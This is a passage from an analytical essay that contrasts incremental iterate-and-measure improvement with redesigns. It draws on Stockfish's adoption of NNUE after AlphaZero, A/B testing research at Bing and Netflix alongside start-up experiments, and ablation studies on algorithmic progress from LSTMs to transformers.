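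The figures in Stockfish's *Useful data* suggest that a typical gain is small. Making the program 1% faster adds about 2.1 Elo points in short games and 1.4 in longer ones. Under limits the project used around 2020, a patch worth about half a point had an even chance of passing the short test, and a patch worth about one point had an even chance of passing the long test. Such gains add up. Stockfish gained 120 points in the first year of Fishtest. In January 2020, the developers announced that Stockfish 11 was 50 points stronger than the previous version and 150 points stronger than version 8, from 2016.

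The hand-written design was still improving when a network replaced its evaluation, so it had not reached a local optimum. But the project's rules confine contributors to small steps. They must test each idea separately, should avoid patches that add ten or more lines, and must show a big benefit for anything complex. They may combine patches that narrowly failed, but only two at a time and only if both are trivial. In the NK model, this is like changing one part at a time and occasionally trying a pair.

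### AlphaZero's two matches

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8. AlphaZero had no hand-written chess knowledge beyond the rules. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value, the expected result of the game. The search plays out many lines from the current position, favouring moves with high probabilities, good values or few previous visits. It averages the values it finds instead of taking the best or worst.

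AlphaZero learned by playing 44 million games against itself. After each game, the training software adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when v matches z, the actual result. The second is small when the network gives high probability to the moves the search favoured, whose shares make up π, so the network learns to predict what a longer search would choose. The last term penalises large weights. Training took about nine hours, but used more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

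AlphaZero won 28 games of its 100-game match against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The 64–36 score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called AlphaZero's result against Stockfish "not particularly meaningful" in a statement to Doggers, quoted in *AlphaZero Chess*. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for deciding when to spend extra time. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on far more processor threads than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also thought the two programs were hard to compare because AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody could buy.

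DeepMind's second match addressed most of these complaints. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and that Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the main engine championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also won shorter matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. McGourty (2018) adds in *AlphaZero really is that good* that AlphaZero also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

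Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and the score of 574.5–425.5 implies a lead of only about 52 Elo points. But AlphaZero was still clearly ahead. The hardware complaint is hard to settle because each program would run badly on the other's machine. Hardware mattered a great deal to ordinary users, who could not have run AlphaZero even if DeepMind had offered it.

By January 2020, ordinary tuning had made Stockfish stronger than Stockfish 8 by about three times that 52-point lead. Gains against an engine's own older versions don't carry over exactly to other opponents, so this does not prove that Stockfish had overtaken the AlphaZero of 2018. But it suggests that repeatedly changing an engine and measuring the results could make up a deficit of that size in a few years.

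### A network fast enough for alpha-beta search

Chess programmers had tried neural evaluation long before AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues list several programs that combined it with alpha-beta search, beginning in 1995 with NeuroChess, which won 13% of its games against the free engine GNU Chess. DeepChess reached a strong grandmaster level in 2016. None of these networks could compete with the best hand-written evaluations, which were much faster. Silver and colleagues also suggested that neural evaluation may suit alpha-beta search poorly, because a network makes occasional large errors and the search tends to select the most extreme evaluations, whereas averaging evaluations lets errors cancel out.

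Yu Nasu solved the speed problem in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. His design, NNUE, is an "efficiently updatable" neural network. Its inputs are simple facts such as "white knight on b1", each either true or false. The first layer adds up a list of weights for every true fact, and a typical move changes only a few facts. When the knight goes from b1 to c3, the engine can therefore update the first layer's sum h without recomputing it:

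h_new = h_old − W(knight on b1) + W(knight on c3)

The remaining layers are so small that an ordinary processor can evaluate them in under a millionth of a second. Graphics chips would not help, since they are efficient only when they receive many positions at once, and Stockfish's search does not supply positions in large batches.

Shogi programmers may have been better placed to find this than chess programmers. According to Silver and colleagues, the engine that won the 2013 world computer shogi championship already used an evaluation with a million features, whose weights its makers had trained on expert games. Replacing that evaluation with a network was a smaller change than replacing a formula that people had written term by term.

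### From shogi to Stockfish

A programmer known as nodchip adapted NNUE to Stockfish. According to a May 2020 forum post quoted on the blog Chess for All Ages (2020), the port had by then existed for about a year. That summer more people began training networks for it, and by mid-July testers were reporting that the new version beat the original. Copeland noted in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined only about half as many positions per second as the original.

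Fishtest confirmed this in 60,000 short games, of which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 92.8 Elo points with an error of about 2. In 40,000 games on eight threads, the gain was 89.5. The network alone added almost as much strength as two releases of ordinary tuning. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the merger on 6 August 2020.

More gains followed immediately. On the day of the merger, a contributor proposed using the network only when material was fairly even and the faster old formula otherwise. *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817)*, a forum thread, gives the test result, a gain of about 17.6 points after only 3,168 games. Few patches of that size had been left to find in the old design.

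The jump is easy to see in ratings that the Computer Chess Index (2026) gives for successive versions.

| Version | Released | Rating, short games | Rating, long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3129 | 3322 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 |
| 12 (first with NNUE) | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 |
| 13 | February 2021 | 3363 | 3534 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 |

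The old evaluation stayed in the program for three more years but was used less and less. When the developers deleted it in 2023, it made up about a quarter of the code and contributed roughly two Elo points, according to their explanation in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). They thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind.

One user's experiment gives some idea of how Stockfish would have progressed without the network. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the user reports running Stockfish 16, from 2023, with only the hand-written evaluation. In fast games it was just 30 to 40 points stronger than the last version before NNUE, so three years of improvements to the rest of the program had helped the old design very little. The test was informal, and it understates what the old design could have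 achieved, because after 2020 contributors tuned the search to work with the network and had little reason to improve the old formula.

### Why the switch was easy

NNUE came from outside the Stockfish project. Stockfish's rules allowed contributors to invent something like it, but rewarded half-point gains in the existing formula, and the first networks for a new design are unlikely to pass a test against an evaluation with a decade of tuning. Nasu developed the idea for another game, and others trained the chess networks in a separate copy of the program, which Stockfish's free licence allowed. NNUE was therefore past its weak early period by the time it was tested on Fishtest. The port saw little activity in the year before the summer of 2020, which suggests that it lacked people willing to train it.

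Fishtest then easily detected the improvement, although its designer had not built it for this purpose. In *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott wrote that its settings were best for measuring small improvements and that he would probably choose others for changes worth 60 to 70 points. A test tuned for small differences can still detect a large one in few games, provided that it measures the right thing. In the same discussion, a developer of the rival engine Komodo described using the test to compare two versions of Komodo, one of which searched one half-move deeper, and the test needed only 273 games.

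Stockfish is built to win games, so its developers did not have to argue about whether a higher score meant a better engine. The measure is still imperfect, because the aggressive pruning that wins games sometimes makes Stockfish miss a short checkmate that a plain search would find. This matters to people who use it to solve chess problems, but no such trade-off was large enough to cast doubt on the 90-point gain.

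Stockfish's developers adopted the neural evaluation less than a month after merging it. The old and new evaluations both turn a position into a number, so the developers could replace one with the other and keep the search, much as speech researchers had replaced Gaussian mixtures with a network. Users needed no new hardware. The network was at first an option that was off by default, so anyone could try it and switch back. The developers turned it on by default later in August and released Stockfish 12 on 2 September. Adopting AlphaZero's full design would have required them to discard the search as well and write for different chips.

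### Stockfish and Leela since 2020

Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that Linscott, the author of Fishtest, helped to start in January 2018, still follows AlphaZero's design. It relies on a large network and at first learned only from its own games. Stockfish beat Leela 54.5–45.5 in the final of the main engine championship in October 2020 and 53–47 in the next final. Leela was still Stockfish's opponent in most major finals when Stockfish 16 came out in 2023.

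Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, and its developers report that Stockfish consistently takes first place in engine championships. They have returned to making repeated changes and measuring the results, and they now do this with the network's structure and training as well as the search. Recent releases have gained about as much strength as those from the years when the evaluation was written by hand.

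The two designs have also become less separate. For version 19, the Stockfish team trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. A large network is too slow for alpha-beta search during a game, but it can score positions in advance, and the small network can learn to approximate those scores. Stockfish, the strongest engine, therefore combines a search that people refined over decades, an evaluation design from shogi, and training data from a descendant of AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish in 2017.

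## A/B testing and the redesign of online products

Companies that run websites and apps test changes much as Fishtest does, but with customers instead of through chess games. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns some users to the current version of a product (A) and others to a changed version (B), then compares the groups on a measure such as clicks or purchases. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. Large companies run tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

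Critics often complain that firms that rely on A/B tests make small improvements to their pages and never rethink their products. Rickard argues in *When A/B Testing Doesn't Work* that A/B tests mean incremental changes, which often bring incremental results.

An A/B test can test a large change as well as a small one. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, quote Netflix staff about testing a complete redesign of the service's layout. They also quote Ya Xu of LinkedIn, who wrote that the company sometimes makes a drastic change that takes it to a lower point at first, because it expects to climb higher from there. The team in the example of the untuned newcomer lacked this patience. Both companies were describing their own good practice, so the quotations show that a firm can treat redesigns this way, but not how many do.

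### How often ideas fail

Most ideas that companies test don't help. The success rate is 15% at Microsoft's search engine Bing and about 10% at Google Ads, Netflix and Booking.com, according to the analytics company Amplitude's summary of a talk by Ron Kohavi, who used to lead experimentation at Microsoft.

Some of the apparent successes are due to chance, as Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) discuss in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. Suppose that a firm tests 100 ideas, of which 10 really help, and that its tests detect 80% of those but also make 2.5% of the useless ideas look helpful by chance. The firm will see eight real successes and about two false ones. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, describes how a team can then add up its winning tests and report that it has raised the share of visitors who buy by 28%, while the executives can see that the share has fallen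 slightly since last year.

A few ideas have very large effects. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a 2020 textbook by Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, describes a change to how Bing displayed ad headlines. The idea waited for months before an engineer tried it. Revenue then rose so sharply that it set off an alert for bugs such as double billing, but the 12% gain was real. It was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone at the time, and the change did no significant harm to the main user-experience measures. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, but a win this large comes only once every few years.

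Someone at Bing had already proposed the headline change, but it was delayed because nobody could tell how good it was. A test that took little effort showed this within hours. The case also shows that a very large gain does not require a redesign, since the engineer had only rearranged some text.

### Many small tests or a few large ones?

The typical chance error in a test, called the standard error, is σ/√n, where n is the number of users and σ measures how much users differ from one another. Detecting an effect a tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as many users. Most effects on a mature site are tiny, so even a company with millions of users has to ration them among its tests.

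In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied how to divide users among A/B tests. In their model, a firm has I ideas and N users. It does not know the true effect Δᵢ of any idea, but it knows the distribution of such effects from past tests and uses this as its prior. Testing idea i on nᵢ users gives an estimate of Δᵢ with standard error σ/√nᵢ, and the nᵢ sum to at most N. The firm then combines each estimate with the prior, launches every idea whose expected effect is now positive, and receives the sum of their true effects.

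Suppose a firm has 100 ideas and enough users to test one of them with a standard error of 1 (the numbers here are invented). If it divides the users equally among all 100 ideas, the standard error of each test rises to 10. Under one prior, each idea has a 1% chance of gaining 50 and otherwise loses 1. Under a second prior, each idea is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 2. The average idea does harm under both priors, so the firm launches only ideas it has tested. The table gives the total gain the firm can expect.

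| Ideas tested | Standard error of each test | Gain if large wins are rare but possible | Gain if all effects are small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 10 | 49 | 0.07 |

A small test with a standard error of 10 can still detect a gain of 50, so a firm that hopes for a gain that large should test as many ideas as it can. Such a test is too imprecise to detect effects of 1 or 2, and running a hundred of them on ideas with effects that small is nearly worthless. A firm whose ideas all have small effects does better with about ten larger tests.

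The general result depends on the tail of the prior, which describes how quickly effects become rarer as they get larger. In the model, the chance of an effect bigger than δ falls roughly as δ^(−α), so a small α means a fat tail, with more extreme effects. An early draft, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), *A/B Testing*, derives the dividing line with a short calculation. Suppose the firm launches only ideas whose results are several standard errors above zero. It will catch nearly every idea better than cσ/√n, where c is a fixed number such as 7, and the value of those ideas is proportional to

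∫ δ · δ^(−(α+1)) dδ, taken from cσ/√n to infinity, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2)

If α is 3, the exponent is 1 and doubling the users in a small test doubles its value. If α is below 3, doubling the users less than doubles the value, so the firm gains by spreading its users over more ideas. If α is above 3, the value more than doubles, and the firm gains by concentrating its users on fewer ideas until the tests are large enough for returns to diminish.

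### What Bing's tests showed

The 2018 draft applied the model to 1,466 tests of changes to Bing's search ranking and interface. The tests had an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The middle half of the results spanned only 0.036%, but the best result was a gain of 1.5%. Bing's staff valued a gain of 1% at hundreds of millions of dollars.

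The draft estimated α at 1.15. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used a later estimate of 1.31. At that value, gains ten times as large are only about 20 times as rare, compared with a thousand times as rare at the dividing line of 3. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the study, which found that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's gains. It also found that testing 20% more ideas on the same number of users would have raised the total gain by about 17%, if the extra ideas were as good as the rest. Bing may have had such ideas available, because in some areas about a fifth of the changes that engineers developed failed a preliminary check and never reached an A/B test, and the 2018 draft found signs that the check predicted test results poorly.

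Firms that run many small tests should be sceptical of modest results. In the 2019 calculation, if the cost of launching an idea equals the value of a 0.01% gain, the firm should launch only ideas whose measured gain is at least 2.39 standard errors above zero, which is stricter than the usual 5% significance rule. Large apparent gains can also be false. A small study reported that rounding the corners of buttons greatly increased clicks, but when Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues ran much larger tests, they found little or no effect.

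The advice to run small tests at Bing also depends on successful searches being a good proxy for what the company ultimately wants. The 2018 draft included two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers considered more important but found very hard to influence. The estimated values of α for these two measures were about 4 and 3.8, on the other side of the threshold, so tests judged by such measures might have to stay large.

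Even with thin tails, a few large tests are not always best. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) found an exact solution for a thin-tailed, bell-shaped prior. As a test gets larger, its value rises from near zero, faster and faster at first, and then levels off, so there is no point in making it much larger after that. In their example, a firm has 1,000 shops or similar units, and testing an idea in all of them would cost 1% of revenue. The best test uses about 110 units. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 890, and a test that large costs more than it is worth.

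In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted bell curves to the results of past Netflix tests. Assuming a pool of 250 million users and no cost per test, they calculated that Netflix should run several orders of magnitude more tests of typical ideas than it did. Adding a fixed cost per test reduced the optimal number, but it was still at least several times larger than the number Netflix ran. The invented firm with small effects should also run more tests if it had ten times as many users, because it could then test all 100 ideas with a standard error of 3.2.

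### Does the pool contain any redesigns?

These results all concern how many ideas to test, so a firm could follow the advice fully by testing a thousand headlines without ever considering a different kind of product.

The model also leaves out what makes redesigns difficult. It assumes that the effects of different ideas add up, which in the NK model happens only when the parts do not depend on each other. It also gives each idea one fixed effect, so it cannot represent a design that does worse at first but improves on the old one after a few rounds of tuning. The Bing data are unlikely to fill this gap, because the 2018 draft excluded tests that ran for more than four weeks. According to the draft, these tests often involved ideas that engineers expected to be valuable.

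Sudijono and colleagues show that, for a given average effect, a firm's total gain rises with the spread of its ideas' effects, because the firm can launch only the good ones. Azevedo and colleagues also suggested in 2018 that Bing look for ideas with a lower average effect but a higher chance of an extreme one. A firm could therefore gain more by replacing some safe ideas with risky redesigns, even if more of them failed, provided that it could identify the good ones by testing.

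*The inequality of A/B testing*, by a consultant who advises companies on their websites, gives reasons to doubt that early tests will show how good a redesign could become. In the consultant's experience, most complete redesigns at first turn a smaller share of visitors into customers, and companies usually respond by going back to the old site and introducing the new one through tests. One client launched a redesign without testing it, and the share rose by 50%, although the new leads were of somewhat lower quality. These are one consultant's recollections, but they fit the idea that a new design can do worse at first because it has not yet been tuned.

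### Start-ups that adopt A/B testing

Making tests easier to run might still lead firms to propose different ideas, since an employee with an unusual suggestion can try it without first persuading a manager. An engineering director at the meal-kit company Blue Apron, quoted by Koning and colleagues, said that one or two teams used to run one or two tests a quarter, but that once the company had a testing platform, it had at least ten tests running at any moment.

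Koning and colleagues followed 35,000 start-ups worldwide from 2015 to 2018, using weekly performance data. At the beginning, 7.6% used A/B testing software, and 16.75% adopted it over the period. In the 2019 draft, adoption was associated with an 11% increase in page views and a 9% to 18% higher rate of introducing new products. Outcomes also became more extreme. Adopters had more weeks with no page views and more weeks with over 100,000, and younger start-ups in particular failed faster.

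The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), reports a 30% to 100% improvement in performance after a year of use. The gap between this and the draft's 11% suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it. The start-ups also chose when to adopt the testing software. A company about to expand may buy it as part of the expansion, and comparing the company with its own past does not remove that bias.

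The increase in new products is evidence against the complaint that firms that run A/B tests only refine their existing products. Koning and colleagues argue in the published version that start-ups use A/B tests as part of a broader strategy of experimentation, not just for one-off incremental changes. However, the number of new products only indirectly shows whether a firm's changes became larger or smaller, because a new product can be a minor variation on an old one. Start-ups with more experienced managers gained the most, which suggests that a testing tool is more useful to people who already have good ideas.

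### Founders with a theory

Many start-ups follow the "lean start-up" method, which the entrepreneurs Steve Blank and Eric Ries popularised. Founders build a simple early version of a product, show it to customers, and use their reactions to decide whether to improve the idea, change it or give it up.

Felin, Gambardella and colleagues argued in *Lean startup and the business model* (2020) that this method gives founders too little guidance on forming hypotheses, that customer feedback can teach founders only so much, and that the experiments tend to produce incremental results. This is the complaint about A/B testing applied to whole businesses. Customers can react to a product they are shown, but may have nothing useful to say about one that nobody has imagined.

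In an article also called *Lean startup and the business model*, Bocken and Snihur answered that the method was never meant for generating ideas. They said its purpose is to reduce uncertainty through repeated experiments and to help founders and their partners learn together, and that new business models can emerge along the way. They largely conceded the first objection, because the initial ideas then have to come from somewhere else. Their claim that new models emerge during experiments challenges the critics more, since a founder who learns why customers reject a product may think of a very different one. In *A scientific method for startups* (2024), Felin and colleagues responded to a later article by Blank and Jonathan Eckhardt, arguing that a theory should guide both the experiments that start-ups run and researchers' studies of them.

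Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues had already tested whether founders benefit from having a theory. For *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), they randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and collected data on them 16 times over about a year. Both groups attended ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The trainers also taught one group to build a framework that predicted how their idea would perform, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The other founders assessed their ideas in their own way.

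The founders who learned to work from a theory performed better and were more likely to "pivot", or switch to a different idea, but no more likely to drop out. In *Confused or unimaginative*, the Innovation Growth Lab explains that they benefited by making fewer errors of two kinds. "Confused" founders pursue a bad idea because of misleadingly good signs, and "unimaginative" ones pass over a good idea that looks bad. A founder can make the second error by rejecting a good redesign that scores poorly before tuning. A theory gives the founder a reason to expect better scores later, and the founder knows what result would prove the theory wrong.

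A larger replication, covering four randomised trials with 759 firms, found that the training did make founders more likely to abandon their ideas. Its effect on pivots was less simple than in the first trial. Trained founders were more likely to pivot a few times, and less likely to pivot repeatedly or not at all.

These trials are better evidence of cause and effect than the study of software adoption, because the training was randomly assigned. They are also useful for this dispute because both groups learned to collect feedback, but only one learned to start from a theory. Alfonso Gambardella worked on both the 2020 trial and the 2020 criticism of lean start-up practice, so the evidence does not come from a neutral party, though random assignment limits how much that could affect the result. A harder problem is that founders who abandon an idea produce no further data on it, so nobody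 can check directly how many abandoned ideas would have succeeded.

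## Language models: from recurrent networks to transformers

Researchers can retrain a language model design from 2012 or 2017 and compare it with a current one. They have used such comparisons to estimate how much of the progress in training came from many small changes and how much from a few redesigns.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of its training. Researchers score the result by its loss, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. Repeating this for all n tokens of a held-out text gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and

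loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at a probability of one quarter the loss would be 1.39. No model can reach a loss of zero, because what people write next is partly unpredictable. Researchers call the unavoidable part the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss.

### How the two designs read text

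Until about 2018, most strong language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each token, learned functions called gates set how much of the memory to erase, how much to add and how much to use for the next prediction. Information from the first token has to remain in memory through 99 updates to affect what the network does at the hundredth. The software also has to finish processing each token before starting the next, so a chip that can do thousands of operations at once is partly idle.

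Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their design, the transformer, relies on attention. For each token i, a language model of this kind computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then combines the information from them in proportion:

output for token i = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wᵢvᵢ

Each v is a list of numbers computed from one token. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that the model has learned to treat as relevant to token i. The first word can therefore affect the hundredth in one step. During training the whole text is available, so the software can process all its tokens at once. That suits graphics chips, and the transformer did well in what Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

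### Old models that beat newer ones

By 2017, the year the transformer appeared, researchers had reported a series of recurrent networks that beat the LSTM. For *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom retuned several of these designs with a large automatic search over their settings. The standard LSTM outperformed the newer designs and set new records on two common collections of test text. The apparent progress had come largely from differences in code and limited tuning in the earlier comparisons.

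Here researchers wrongly preferred redesigns because nobody had tuned the incumbent properly, which is the opposite of the mistake in the untuned newcomer example. Tuning the old and new designs equally corrects both mistakes.

Sharan Narang and colleagues found something similar for transformers in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They put many published changes to the transformer into one codebase and tested them on the same tasks. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and those that did were mostly minor changes or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspected that gains depend heavily on implementation details. They mostly did not retune the settings for each variant, so a few of the failures may have been good designs that needed tuning. Even so, a change is of little use to the field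 if its gains disappear when another team copies it.

### Reverting one change at a time

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new training method reduces the computation needed to match an old one. If the old method needs 10^18 arithmetic operations to reach a given loss and the new one needs 10^17, the gain is 10. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods produced a gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, in addition to the growth in computing power.

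Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes had produced that gain. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, changing one component at a time and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
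| Newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW, not plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| Newer way of encoding the order of tokens (rotary) | 1.44 |
| Newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of adjustments | under 1.05 |

No single change reached a gain of 2. The newest popular rule for adjusting weights, Muon, appeared after the period they studied.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the step from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain over the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with the LSTM directly, they measured a 7.9-fold gain. They explain the shortfall by analogy with a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts do not fit it. Comparing the two engines in the modern car would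 therefore overrate the modern engine. In the NK model's terms, the parts depend on each other, so the loss measured after reverting one part of a tuned design includes the effect of the misfit as well as the part's own contribution.

They found the same pattern in four changes made since 2017, which should have given 3.55 together but gave 1.33. That comparison is less secure because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, and the individual training runs give 2.7, much closer to the prediction. For the full comparison with the LSTM, the individual runs give 5.9, even further below 21.7.

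### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this small scale, far below 22,000-fold, even after adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokens and other changes. They then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. Extending the curves to the computation that notable models used in 2017 gave a gain of about 77-fold.

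We can derive this growth from the shape of the curves. Suppose that with computation C the old design has a reducible loss of aC^(−α) and the new design has bC^(−β). The compute-equivalent gain G is the number for which the new design, using only C/G, matches the old one using C:

aC^(−α) = b(C/G)^(−β)

Solving for G gives

G = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain G is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, G grows with C. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so G grows as C^0.28 and nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's computation rises tenfold. Their imitation of a 2017 transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the gain from changes since then is roughly the same at every scale.

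A small test can lead researchers to pick the wrong design. In an invented example, α is 0.05, β is 0.10, and the two designs perform equally well at 10^18 operations.

| Computation | Reducible loss, old design | Reducible loss, new design | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 0.1 |
| 10^18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 100 |

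A team that tests at 10^16 operations finds that the new design needs ten times as much computation as the old one, so it drops the new design. More tuning at that scale would not help, because the new design's advantage appears only in larger models.

In the experiments, the transformer was well ahead at the smallest scale, so a small test would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its value. Small tests did mislead researchers about how to divide computation between a larger model and more text. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model, so that ten times the computation meant about 5.4 times the weights and 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and text should grow in equal proportion, so that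 ten times the computation meant about 3.2 times as much of each. People call this rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained with it.

One problem with Kaplan and colleagues' method was that it relied on small models. The two rules lead to nearly the same efficiency at those sizes and diverge only in much larger runs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests that the error lasted two years because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

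### What the 88% includes

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, and broke down the total gain over the LSTM as follows, allowing for rounding:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Since the gains multiply, they compared the logarithms of the gains. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total logarithm and Chinchilla scaling for about 16%, or 88% together. The remaining gain is a factor of 2.6. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, account for a factor of 2, an estimate they took from other studies. All the other changes they tested gave a combined factor of about 1.3.

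The 88% is therefore the share from all changes whose value grows with scale, not only redesigns. It includes Chinchilla scaling, which altered no part of the model. Researchers found it by training many models, measuring them and correcting a setting. That makes it an example of iterate-and-measure, though few could afford to train so many models. The transformer's 72% is the better estimate of what a redesign contributed.

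That estimate relies on a very long extrapolation, since 2023 models used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 when the curves start from the loss measured at 10^16 operations. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the gain throughout this range, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

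A badly tuned LSTM would also distort the result, as Melis and colleagues had shown in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM's settings from that study, searched for good learning rates for every design, and checked that one layer worked better than two. They also left out dropout, the random switching-off of units used in AlexNet, because the LSTM did better without it. But they acknowledge that the field took years to find good ways to scale transformers, and that they found very little research on scaling LSTMs. Some of the difference in exponents could therefore be due to lock-in.

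Their total of 3,360 is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. The remaining factor could come from data or from many small changes they didn't test. If small changes produced all of it, everything besides the transformer and Chinchilla scaling would account for about 28% of the logarithm of the total, up from 12%.

### Small changes the experiments could not measure

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend more on finding new architectures than on refining existing ones. The 72% figure overstates how well their experiments support this, because the experiments measure loss per operation in small models that read 128 tokens at a time, about a paragraph.

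An experiment at that length cannot detect improvements that let models read long documents. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but its memory use made long ones impractical. Byrnes describes how a 2019 change called multi-query attention solved this problem but made the model worse at any given length. Later versions recovered most of the lost quality and kept the memory savings. Researchers had accepted lower quality to save memory, and this eventually led to a better design.

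Small changes can also make a large training run possible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, point out that as models grow, adjustments can become uncontrollably large, memory can run out and training can become too slow. They think most work on model design has contributed mainly by removing such obstacles. Gundlach and colleagues agree that some changes with small measured gains make training much more stable. If a modern run would fail without those changes, part of the transformer's extrapolated gain of 352 depends on them, but an ablation on a tiny model does not measure that contribution.

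Better training text has also improved language models. Patel and Han combined model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, training models with up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better models gave 3.7. Much of the work on data is purely iterate-and-measure, since people try a new filter, train a model and see whether it scores better. The gains from data and from models were mostly independent, so researchers could improve one without redoing the other. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

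Byrnes makes his own rough estimate using nanochat, a small open program by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning methods 5, and code better suited to the hardware 2.5. He says he has no experience training language models, but his guesses show how several moderate improvements could combine into a large one without another redesign after the transformer.

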